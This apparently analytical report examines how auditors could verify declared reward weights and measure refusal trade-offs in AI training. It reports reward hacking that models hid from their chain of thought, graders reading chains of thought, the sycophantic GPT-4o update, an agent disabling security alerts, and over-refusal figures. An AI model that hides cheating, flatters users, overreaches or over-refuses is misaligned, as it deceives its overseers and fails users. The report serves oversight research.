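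The table is weaker evidence than it looks because the study trained each configuration only once. Two of the six reward rules were the same equal weighting, coded in two different ways. They gave syntax scores of 0.926 and 0.869 for the Llama model that had seen the examples, and 0.664 and 0.839 for the one that hadn't. (The scores cover only flowcharts the software could read, 88 out of 105 in one run and 39 in the other, so the two averages cover different flowcharts.) Among the models that hadn't seen the examples, extra weight raised its target in five of six cases compared with one version of equal weighting, and in three of six compared with the other.

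So some of Llama's fall to 0.662 may have been due to chance. This is a problem for anyone relying on coefficients, because the same coefficients can produce quite different models. A developer could run one declared recipe several times and release the model whose priorities it preferred. Its declaration would be accurate but would not disclose that it had chosen between runs.

### Weights that change during training

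Some methods have no fixed coefficients to declare. The Amazon team's main proposal is to let the software adjust the weights as training goes on. After each batch, it updates the weight $w_i$ of each objective by the rule

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

$\eta$ and $\mu$ set the speed of the adjustment. $I_i$ measures how much the training step that would improve objective $i$ has in common with the step that would improve all the objectives together. An objective gains weight if the model still has a lot to learn about it and learning it helps with the others. In the team's maths experiment, accuracy, brevity and clarity each started with a third of the weight. Brevity's weight quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing.

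Nobody chose the later coefficients, so a developer could honestly declare a third each and describe only the start of training. Developers also have a good reason to use the method, because under GRPO it matched the best accuracy of the fixed weightings with responses of about 650 tokens instead of 830 or more.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose a faster version in *SAW*. It adds less than 3% to training time, whereas they found that the Amazon method adds around 160% to 190%, so developers may be more likely to adopt the faster version. For each batch, the software divides the standard deviation of each component's scores by their average. This ratio is high when responses still differ a lot on that component, and low when the model has mostly mastered it. Each component's weight is its ratio divided by the sum of all the components' ratios. Developers who have priorities among the components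 can then multiply these weights by their own.

A model might already give mostly correct answers but often get the format wrong. Suppose its correctness scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, a ratio of 0.1, and its format scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.27, a ratio of 0.9. The weights are then 0.1 for correctness and 0.9 for format. If the developer has declared that correctness matters twice as much as format, the software doubles the correctness weight to 0.2. Format still counts 4.5 times as much as correctness, despite the declared priority. Once the model has learned both equally well, correctness again gets twice the weight of format.

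This kind of rule also makes new settings matter. In ordinary training, adding a constant to a component's scores has no effect. But the ratio in SAW depends on the average score, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and the software raises some scores to keep the averages positive. If someone enters −1 instead of 0 as the lowest possible format score, every format score rises by 1 before the calculation. In the example, the format weight drops from 0.9 to 0.68 and the correctness weight more than triples, to 0.32. An auditor would need to see the rule, all its settings and the weights it produced at every step.

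### What a KL coefficient can do to a model's reasoning

The KL coefficient can affect a reasoning model's chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers, though the coefficient's name doesn't suggest this. This happens when the KL penalty covers everything the model writes. Developers and outside evaluators want the chain of thought to be candid because they read it for signs of cheating or worse.

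In preliminary experiments in 2026, researchers trained open-weight models on coding problems that the models could almost never solve honestly, but whose tests had loopholes. They pointed out the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat anyway, since only passing the tests earned a reward. Without a KL penalty, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model tended to discuss the cheating in its chain of thought. With the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ set to 0.02, it more often cheated without mentioning it. This difference held in three repeats. A Qwen model often didn't mention its cheating even without the penalty, and almost never mentioned it with the penalty.

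This probably happened because the models could find these loopholes without writing about them. Discussing a loophole then earned no extra reward but did incur a penalty, because the reference model would rarely have written such text. The chain of thought drifted back towards ordinary-looking problem-solving while the models kept cheating in their code. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, the share of silent cheating fell by roughly half. Declaring a $\beta$ of 0.02 would not distinguish between the two versions.

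The loopholes were few and simple, and the leading companies haven't disclosed whether they apply such a penalty to reasoning. Still, an auditor who saw $\beta$ rise would probably conclude that the developer wanted to keep the model closer to its starting point, which sounds reassuring. They would have no reason to suspect that the model might become less open about cheating.

### Same coefficients, different priorities

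The flowchart study also shows that behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. Two reward rules gave each of the three quality scores a third of the weight, but one gave −1 to a flowchart that the software couldn't read and the other gave it 0. For Qwen, switching from −1 to 0 cut the syntax score from 0.888 to 0.750 and raised readability from 0.923 to 0.964. After the switch, Qwen used nearly the same simple layout for every description, which was easy to read but broke about a quarter of the notation's rules. For Llama, the switch made no significant difference.

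An insider can change a model's priorities in many ways without changing the coefficients. For example, they could add a line to a grader's written rubric telling it to mark down answers that are unfair to the company. The grader's name, version and coefficient can all stay the same. They could also change the mix of training prompts. A safety grader may score answers differently from one another only on risky prompts, so if those fall from 10% of the mix to 2%, the grader has a fifth as many chances to influence the model. What the model learns from harmless prompts, where being helpful is always rewarded, will then have more influence on how it responds to risky ones.

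A new reward component is easier to catch than a change to an existing one, because it would add a row to a complete list of coefficients, as the new signal behind the update that made OpenAI's model flatter users would have done. Such a list would not show a change to what an existing grader reads or what an existing penalty covers. Two leading companies have accidentally changed what a grader reads.

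### Graders that could read the chain of thought

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. If a grader reads an admission of cheating there, it may mark the response down, and the model may then learn to leave out the admission instead of giving up the cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, saw OpenAI's account in draft. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the problem by scanning earlier training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on the chain of thought.

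The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI argued that the exposure had done little harm. Its graders gave much the same rewards with or without access to the chain of thought, and a general measure of how easy the models are to monitor stayed fairly steady through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that measure unaffected.

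Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare but important effects. For example, if the model mentioned wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked down only those responses, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

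Some doubt remains partly because OpenAI treats the amount of training involved as commercially sensitive. In this scenario the grader penalizes only 15 responses in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The reviewer thought that a training run of this size might still put more pressure on the chain of thought than almost any published experiment. OpenAI responded with its own experiments, in which various amounts of such training did not change several properties of the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments used more affected responses than the training of any released model. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties tested, but pointed out that a rare admission of bad intentions might be more sensitive to such training.

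The review also finds that the evidence would be entirely unconvincing to a reader who assumed OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people. The reviewer did not suspect OpenAI of this, and OpenAI had added the most important missing facts when asked. But an auditor looking for a covert change has to allow for that possibility, and so needs the records themselves rather than a summary.

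Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have responded to the earlier discovery by changing its procedures so that this couldn't happen again.

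These companies missed the problem even though they had complete access to their own code and coefficients and good reasons to avoid it. An outsider with only the coefficients could not have found it, because a coefficient does not show what text the grader could read. OpenAI found it by searching stored training runs for a specific fault.

Even a search like that only shows what text a grader had access to. The chain of thought seems to have had little effect on the scores from OpenAI's graders, so an auditor would also want to know whether the text a grader received changed its scores.

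### What a declaration proves, and which records it needs

A declaration of coefficients backed by a log that nobody can edit proves that the training software multiplied certain scores by certain numbers at certain times. Auditors can use it to catch an engineer who simply changes a number, and to see who changed it and when. If two runs shared the same code, graders, prompts and starting model, a difference in coefficients is also good evidence that somebody wanted a different balance, even if they failed to get it. But comparing coefficients doesn't show whether the balance of the model's behaviour changed, even when the coefficients match.

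The other changes in this section would each leave a trace somewhere else:

| Undeclared change | Would the coefficients show it? | Record that would |
|---|---|---|
| Someone halves a weight | Yes | Configuration log |
| The software adjusts weights during training | Only the starting values | Weights applied at every step, with the rule and its settings |
| Someone adds a condition to a reward, or changes the score for invalid output | No | Reward code used in the run |
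| A grader gets new instructions or extra text | No | Complete requests sent to the grader, with its replies |
| A penalty spreads to the chain of thought | No | Log of which tokens each penalty covered |
| Risky prompts become rarer | No | List of prompts used, in order |
| The developer picks a favourite from several runs | No | Register of all runs, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing |
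| The model learns from the outputs of an earlier, altered model | No | Origin of every set of training data |

The last row is based on Redwood Research's review. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, so a fault in one model's chain of thought could pass to its successors even if the company had corrected the original mistake. An auditor who looked only at the latest run would find nothing wrong.

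The most useful single record is probably a random sample of scored responses. Each entry should contain the prompt, the chain of thought, the answer, the full request to every grader, the separate scores, and the total that the software used. The auditor can apply the declared coefficients and rule to the scores and check whether the totals match. If they don't, either a coefficient is false or something is missing from the declaration. The auditor can also resend the requests to the graders without the chain of thought, much as OpenAI did, and see whether the scores change.

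The number of responses an auditor must sample depends on what the auditor already knows. In the scenario from Redwood Research's review, the admissions appear in 0.1% of the responses that the faulty grader scored. An auditor who knew which grader had seen the chain of thought could sample about 3,000 of the responses it scored and have a 95% chance of including at least one admission. An auditor who didn't know would have to sample about 200,000 responses from the whole run for the same chance.

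## How can a behavioural trade-off be measured precisely enough to attest?

Testing the finished model avoids most of these record-keeping problems, but is hard to do precisely. Before signing a statement that a model wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, an auditor needs to know that another laboratory would also get about 5%, and that a result of 7% next quarter would mean the model had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic published refusal figures in 2026, but didn't design them to support such a statement.

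### Two refusal rates

The simplest proposal is a pair of rates: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses, known as over-refusal. An auditor needs both, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. To make the pair repeatable, the declaration has to fix:

- The list of prompts, with each one marked harmful or harmless.
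- The sampling settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the amount of reasoning allowed and the number of answers per prompt.
- The system prompt.
- The model version, including any separate classifiers that screen requests and answers.
- The judge, meaning the person or AI model that reads each answer and classifies it.
- The scoring rule, which defines what counts as a refusal.

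The system prompt can change the behaviour an auditor measures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave some worse responses about suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely addressed by updating claude.ai's system prompt. An auditor who tested the models only without a system prompt would have missed that improvement.

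Changes to a model's classifiers can alter its measured behaviour within days. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and when Fable's classifiers block a request, a weaker model answers instead. In June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered that switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days the same question got a normal answer under the same model name.

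Testers also disagreed about how to score the substitute answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included them in Fable 5's results. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the substitute answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

### A position on the frontier

A second proposal is to declare where the model sits on a helpfulness-harm curve. Grading helpfulness catches vague or watered-down answers that a count of refusals would miss. The declaration needs everything on the list above, plus a fixed helpfulness scale and other models for comparison, since one model gives only a single point, which can't show where the frontier lies.

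The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, contains a chart of this kind, which plots how often models handle harmful requests safely against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, which OpenAI calls a Pareto improvement.

An improvement on both measures doesn't show that the developer's priorities stayed the same. Suppose an old model complied with 5% of harmful requests and refused 5% of harmless ones, and better training could now reduce both rates to 2%. A developer that used nearly all of that gain to improve helpfulness might instead release a model that complied with 4.9% of harmful requests and refused 0.5% of harmless ones. Both rates would be lower than the old model's, even though the developer had given harmlessness a lower priority.

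Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, offers a rough way to separate a model's skill from its priorities. It treats the model as if it gave every request a suspicion score and refused anything above a cut-off. It also assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. If $H$ is the refusal rate for harmful requests and $F$ the rate for harmless ones, then

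$$d' = z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and $c$ measures how reluctant it is to refuse.

| Version | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 91% | 5% | 2.99 | 0.15 |
| New, stricter | 95% | 9% | 2.99 | −0.15 |
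| New, more skilled | 95% | 3% | 3.53 | 0.12 |

Both new versions refuse more harmful requests, but only the stricter one clearly makes a different trade-off. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 had become stricter in this sense. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. The two bell curves are an approximation, so I would be wary of reading much into small changes in $c$.

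One model can also have several operating points. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as high-risk, and to follow stricter rules for users thought to be under 18. A declaration would need separate figures for each group.

### A profile over held-out tests

A trade-off profile gives separate figures for each topic and group of users, so it could show that a model had become more lenient on one subject while its average stayed the same, provided the prompts cover that subject. The declaration has to fix the categories and the number of prompts in each, or a change in the mix of prompts will look like a change in the model.

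It also has to specify how the tester chose the prompts. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations that its existing models didn't yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. This is a sensible way to find remaining faults, but it can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of mishandling each prompt in a large pool. If a tester collects the prompts it got wrong and runs the same model on them again, the failure rate drops from 100% to about 10%. A tester can avoid this by choosing prompts without looking at any model's answers, or by running the old model again on the finished set.

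### Are the published figures comparable?

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with hacking. Anthropic announced that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.2, released in November, it gave only a relative figure, about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, according to its evaluators.

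Nobody could rank the two companies' models from these numbers. OpenAI's figure covers deliberate attacks, while Anthropic's session figure covers ordinary use and includes requests that the safeguards were right to block. The units also differ. If each request in a 20-request session has a 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, they will trigger in about 5% of sessions. The 55% reduction has no starting rate and covers only one side of the trade-off. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but an auditor would need the share of harmful requests the new ones still block.

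Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also notes that older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks partly because attackers designed those prompts to beat them. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health results nineteen days after publishing the model's system card, because it had found a misconfigured test.

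Companies' figures can be compared if the same people run the same tests on each company's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models, as OpenAI describes. An outside auditor could similarly test every company's models with one set of prompts and one judge.

### How many prompts does it take?

A measured refusal rate varies by chance, because the test uses only a sample of possible requests. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of noticing that a rate has moved from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it hasn't moved. With a separate random sample of prompts for each version, the number needed per version is roughly

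$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 7%, the formula gives about 2,200 prompts per version. A rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,150 because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

The auditor needs fewer prompts if both versions get the same ones. Suppose 3% of prompts switch from answered to refused and 1% switch the other way. Over-refusal still rises by two points, but the auditor now needs only about 780 prompts, because the prompts that didn't switch add no noise to the comparison. Drawing more answers to each prompt helps less. Ten answers to each of 220 prompts make 2,200 answers, but if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they give only about as much precision as 400 answers to different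 prompts.

A profile with many metrics produces false alarms. If a model hasn't changed and an auditor tests 50 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each metric at the 0.1% level. This brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but detecting a rise in a metric from 5% to 7% then takes about 4,800 prompts per metric, or 240,000 for each version of the model.

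Testing in two stages takes about half as many prompts. The auditor first screens all 50 metrics at the 5% level, with 2,200 prompts each, and should expect two or three false alarms. They then retest only the flagged metrics at the 2% level, on 4,800 fresh prompts each. An unchanged metric has a 0.1% chance of failing both tests, the same as under the Bonferroni correction. The auditor has about a 77% chance of catching a real rise from 5% to 7% in one metric. They have to write this plan down before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to keep testing until the preferred answer appears.

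### Setting a tolerance band

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a model stayed the same, because a small test can easily miss a real change. With only 100 prompts per version, an auditor would miss a rise in a behaviour's rate from 5% to 7% about nine times in ten, and so would pass the changed model.

To attest that a behaviour has not changed, an auditor should have to show that any change is acceptably small, not just fail to detect one. The auditor first sets a tolerance band around the declared rate, and signs only if the whole confidence interval fits inside it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Suppose the declared over-refusal rate is 5% and the tolerance band runs from 3% to 7%. If the model refuses 123 of 2,200 harmless prompts, the measured rate is 5.6% and the 90% confidence interval runs from 4.8% to 6.4%, so the auditor can sign. If it refuses 17 of 300,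 the measured rate is 5.7%, but the interval runs from 3.5% to 7.9%, so the auditor can't sign.

The band should be narrower for metrics where small changes matter more. A two-point rise in over-refusal is an annoyance, but a two-point rise in help with making weapons could be a disaster. The auditor should also test the same version of the model several times, on different days and servers, to measure how much the result varies when the model hasn't changed. If it varies by more than the band allows, the test needs improving before anyone can attest to the result.

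Retraining adds another source of variation. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small models with seven versions of a safety method, three times each. The standard deviation of the share of safe answers across the three runs was ten percentage points for one version and under one point for another. So a narrow band that can work well for checking that a company is still serving the model it declared may flag an honest rerun of the same recipe when the company retrains the model.

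The auditor should compare every new version with the original declaration as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise a developer could raise a refusal rate from 5% to 11% over four releases, adding 1.5 points each time, while keeping each release within two points of the one before.

### When the judge changes

The measured rate also depends on the judge's mistakes. If the true refusal rate is $p$, and the judge recognizes a share $s$ of real refusals but wrongly labels a share $f$ of other answers as refusals, the measured rate is

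$$m=sp+f(1-p)$$

If a model truly refuses 5% of harmless requests, a judge with $s=95\%$ and $f=1\%$ will report 5.7%. Switching to a judge with the same $s$ but an $f$ of 3% raises the reported rate to 7.6% for the same model. A new judge can also hide a real change. If the true rate rises to 7%, a judge that recognizes 80% of refusals and never mislabels other responses as refusals will report 5.6%, just below the original 5.7%.

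Real judges can differ by far more than this. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had two judges score the same 1,000 answers from one model. Their own judge rated 786 of them safe, while one from an earlier training method called Safe RLHF rated only 94 safe. Human experts agreed that 714 of the 786 were safe, so the older judge was far too strict on these answers. Pandit and colleagues think it reacted to alarming words, since it marked down a reply that advised the user to call a locksmith. An auditor who switched from the older judge to the newer one between two tests would have reported that unsafe answers had fallen from 91% to 21%.

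People aren't a perfectly fixed standard either. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reported that crowdworkers comparing answers had 67% agreement on safety and 69% on helpfulness.

If an auditor has to replace a judge, both the old and new judges should score stored answers from both versions of the model. Because the stored answers don't change, a jump in the old version's score can only come from the judge. Human labels for a few hundred answers also let the auditor estimate the judge's true-positive rate $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, and then calculate the true rate of the behaviour from the measured rate $m$ as $p=(m-f)/(s-f)$. The auditor needs labelled answers from each version, because a new model may phrase its refusals in a way the judge doesn't recognize.

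### Training to a declared target

So far the operating point has been something that the auditor discovers after training. A developer can instead choose it in advance and let the training software find the weight that produces it. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF was the first method to do this for language models with a separate limit on harm. It trains a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and then solves

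$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest average harm score that the developer will accept. The software turns this into the problem

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\right)$$

and alternates between two steps. It trains the model for a while on the score $r-\lambda c$, and then checks the average harm of recent answers. If that is above $\tau$, the software raises the multiplier $\lambda$; if it is below, the software lowers it. The multiplier does the same job as a harm coefficient, but nobody has to choose its final value.

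In the comply-or-refuse example, complying scored 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm. If the developer sets the harm limit at 0.27, the model can comply at most 27% of the time.

| Change to the set-up | Multiplier that training finds | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 27% |
| Harm scores and harm limit both tripled | 1.0 | 27% |
| β halved | 2.5 | 27% |
| Reference model complies 10% of the time | 0.8 | 27% |

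With a fixed weight, changes like these moved compliance by tens of percentage points. Here the multiplier adjusts to offset them. A developer who declared a limit of 27% could meet it in all four versions, while an auditor comparing multipliers would see the weight on harm fall by nearly three-quarters because of immaterial changes.

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Crowdworkers rated 53% of its answers to the test prompts harmful before training and 2.5% after three rounds. The researchers also compared the first round with ordinary training at seven fixed harm weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two qualities better but still improved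 the model less than Safe RLHF did.

This doesn't prove that every fixed weight is worse. With a KL penalty, if the multiplier settles at some value, keeping it fixed at that value from the start has the same theoretical optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage must have come from the path training took, or from reaching a good weight between the seven tested.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that the average harm of the optimal model never rises as the multiplier $\lambda$ increases, so software can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. They call the result a "shadow price" for harm. Their method applies the multiplier while a frozen model generates answers, for example by sampling several and choosing the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. Somebody could therefore change the operating point without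 changing the model's weights, which is another reason to fix the sampling settings in any declaration.

A declared limit also has weaknesses. It is a ceiling, so if the most helpful model is already below it, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit no longer determines the behaviour. It is in the cost model's units, so switching to a cost model whose scores are a third as large would loosen the limit unless the developer adjusted it to match. It also applies to the average harm score, so a model could meet a limit of zero with ninety-nine answers that score −1 and one that scores 50, since they average −0.49.

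### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues argue against adjusting the multiplier during training, saying that it makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over training, while a developer releases one particular model. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) also had trouble with stability when they extended the method to models that handle images, and they added a bound to control the instability.

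Pandit and colleagues instead use a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\left(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau,\,0\right)$$

The best model under this rule must score at least as high as the best model that stays within the limit and so incurs no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its advantage in helpfulness over that model. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10, that advantage is at most 10, so a $\lambda$ of 200 keeps the excess harm to 0.05 or less.

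In the comply-or-refuse example, any penalty weight $\lambda$ of 3 or more gives exactly 27% compliance, so a developer could cut $\lambda$ from 300 to 3 without affecting the ideal model. Loosening the limit $\tau$ even slightly would change the model's behaviour. The limit is therefore the number worth declaring, even when the weight is fixed.

The experimental evidence for the fixed penalty is less clear. In 1,172 comparisons, people preferred answers from the model trained with it to Safe RLHF's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. But Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, and the better cost model may explain most of the gain.

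### Limits with a statistical guarantee

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* addresses the problem with averages. Its method, RAD, sorts the new model's answers and a reference model's answers separately by harm score, then compares them percentile by percentile. Training has to achieve a minimum total improvement, and the developer can give the worst percentiles extra weight.

This is stricter than a limit on the average, but it still allows rare, severe failures. Suppose all the reference model's answers score 0 and the required improvement is 10, the value used in the experiments. If 90% of the new model's answers score −12 and the other 10% score +30, the improvement is 10.8 and the model passes, although a tenth of its answers have become much worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if such reversals disappear, but report that they typically shrink towards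 zero during training.

The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Five of the seven RAD versions did better on average, with the best reaching 97%, and two did worse. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that none of the models had trained on, GPT-4o-mini chose the best RAD version's answers 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25% of the time. Each had only three training runs, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

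RAD doesn't put a confidence level on its result. HC-RLHF, from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, does. The developer sets aside some prompts before training begins. During training, the software aims for a harm level comfortably below the limit, partly because checking many candidate models against the same data makes some of them look safer than they are. It then tests the finished model on the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on its average harm:

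$$U=\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average harm score on the $m$ reserved prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence level. The developer releases the model only if the bound $U$ is at or below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 2. At 90% confidence $t$ is about 1.28, so with 4,000 prompts the bound is −0.06 and the model passes. With 400 prompts the bound is +0.03, so the software returns "No Solution Found" even though the average is the same.

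In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%, and zero failures in 30 independent trials is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the method met it. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects bad models. In a separate comparison, with one trial at each of five harm limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

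Of these methods, this one comes closest to what an auditor would sign, but its guarantee has three limits. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes real users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. It also relies on the cost model used in training, so the reserved prompts can't reveal harm that this model misses. Finally, it covers only one attempt. If a developer trained ten unsafe models and each had a 10% chance of passing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one passed. An auditor would therefore need to run the final test with a judge other than the training cost model, and to see a record of every model that had already failed it.

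## Which changes in priority would behavioural measurements miss?

An auditor can measure a refusal rate to within half a percentage point and still miss a change in priorities. The change may affect a behaviour that nobody tested, cancel out when results are averaged, or appear too rarely for the test to catch. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

### An update that passed its tests

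OpenAI's own measurements missed a change in priorities in its April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

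The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

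Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

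The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward component. Both counted users' approval as success, so a more flattering model would tend to do better on both. An auditor who based a helpfulness score on user ratings might well have reported an improvement.

A log of changes to the reward would have shown an auditor a new entry for user ratings, with a date and a coefficient, but the auditor would have needed more detail to see that the primary signal had weakened. Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary signal had a coefficient of 1 and that OpenAI added the ratings at 0.5. If the two scores were uncorrelated and had the same spread, the primary signal's effective weight under GRPO would fall from 1 to 0.89, even though its coefficient was still 1. If the spread of the ratings were three times as large, the primary signal's effective weight would fall to 0.55, below the ratings'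 0.83.

Even a complete log of reward coefficients would not have predicted the flattery. User ratings are often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The changes to memory and data would not have appeared in the log. OpenAI's staff knew everything the log would have contained and still launched the model. But the new entry for user ratings would have given an auditor a good reason to test for flattery, because people often like being agreed with.

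That suggests that whenever a developer adds or strengthens a reward component, the auditor should test for the most obvious way a model could overdo it, such as flattery for user ratings or leaving out important information for a brevity score. The developer should also keep the old model, so that an auditor who thinks of a new test later can run it on both versions.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that it would let expert testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics looked good. In July 2026 it said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks, after failures that its existing tests had missed. It turned those incidents into new tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production.

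Some failures are hard to anticipate. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI now also gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to look for failures by changing the task, watching how the model responds and adapting their next attempt. This helps find behaviours that nobody has listed, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure.

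### When the average stays the same

Suppose an auditor gives a model the same 1,000 harmless prompts before and after an update, and it refuses 60 each time. Fifty of the prompts concern one political actor.

| Prompts | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the political actor | 50 | 1 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
| About everything else | 950 | 59 (6.2%) | 50 (5.3%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |

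The overall rate is identical, so an auditor who attested only to that rate would report no change. But the model is now ten times as likely to refuse a question about this actor. The new refusals may protect the actor if they block requests for criticism, or work against the actor if they block requests for campaign help, so the auditor needs to record what each prompt requested as well as whom it concerned.

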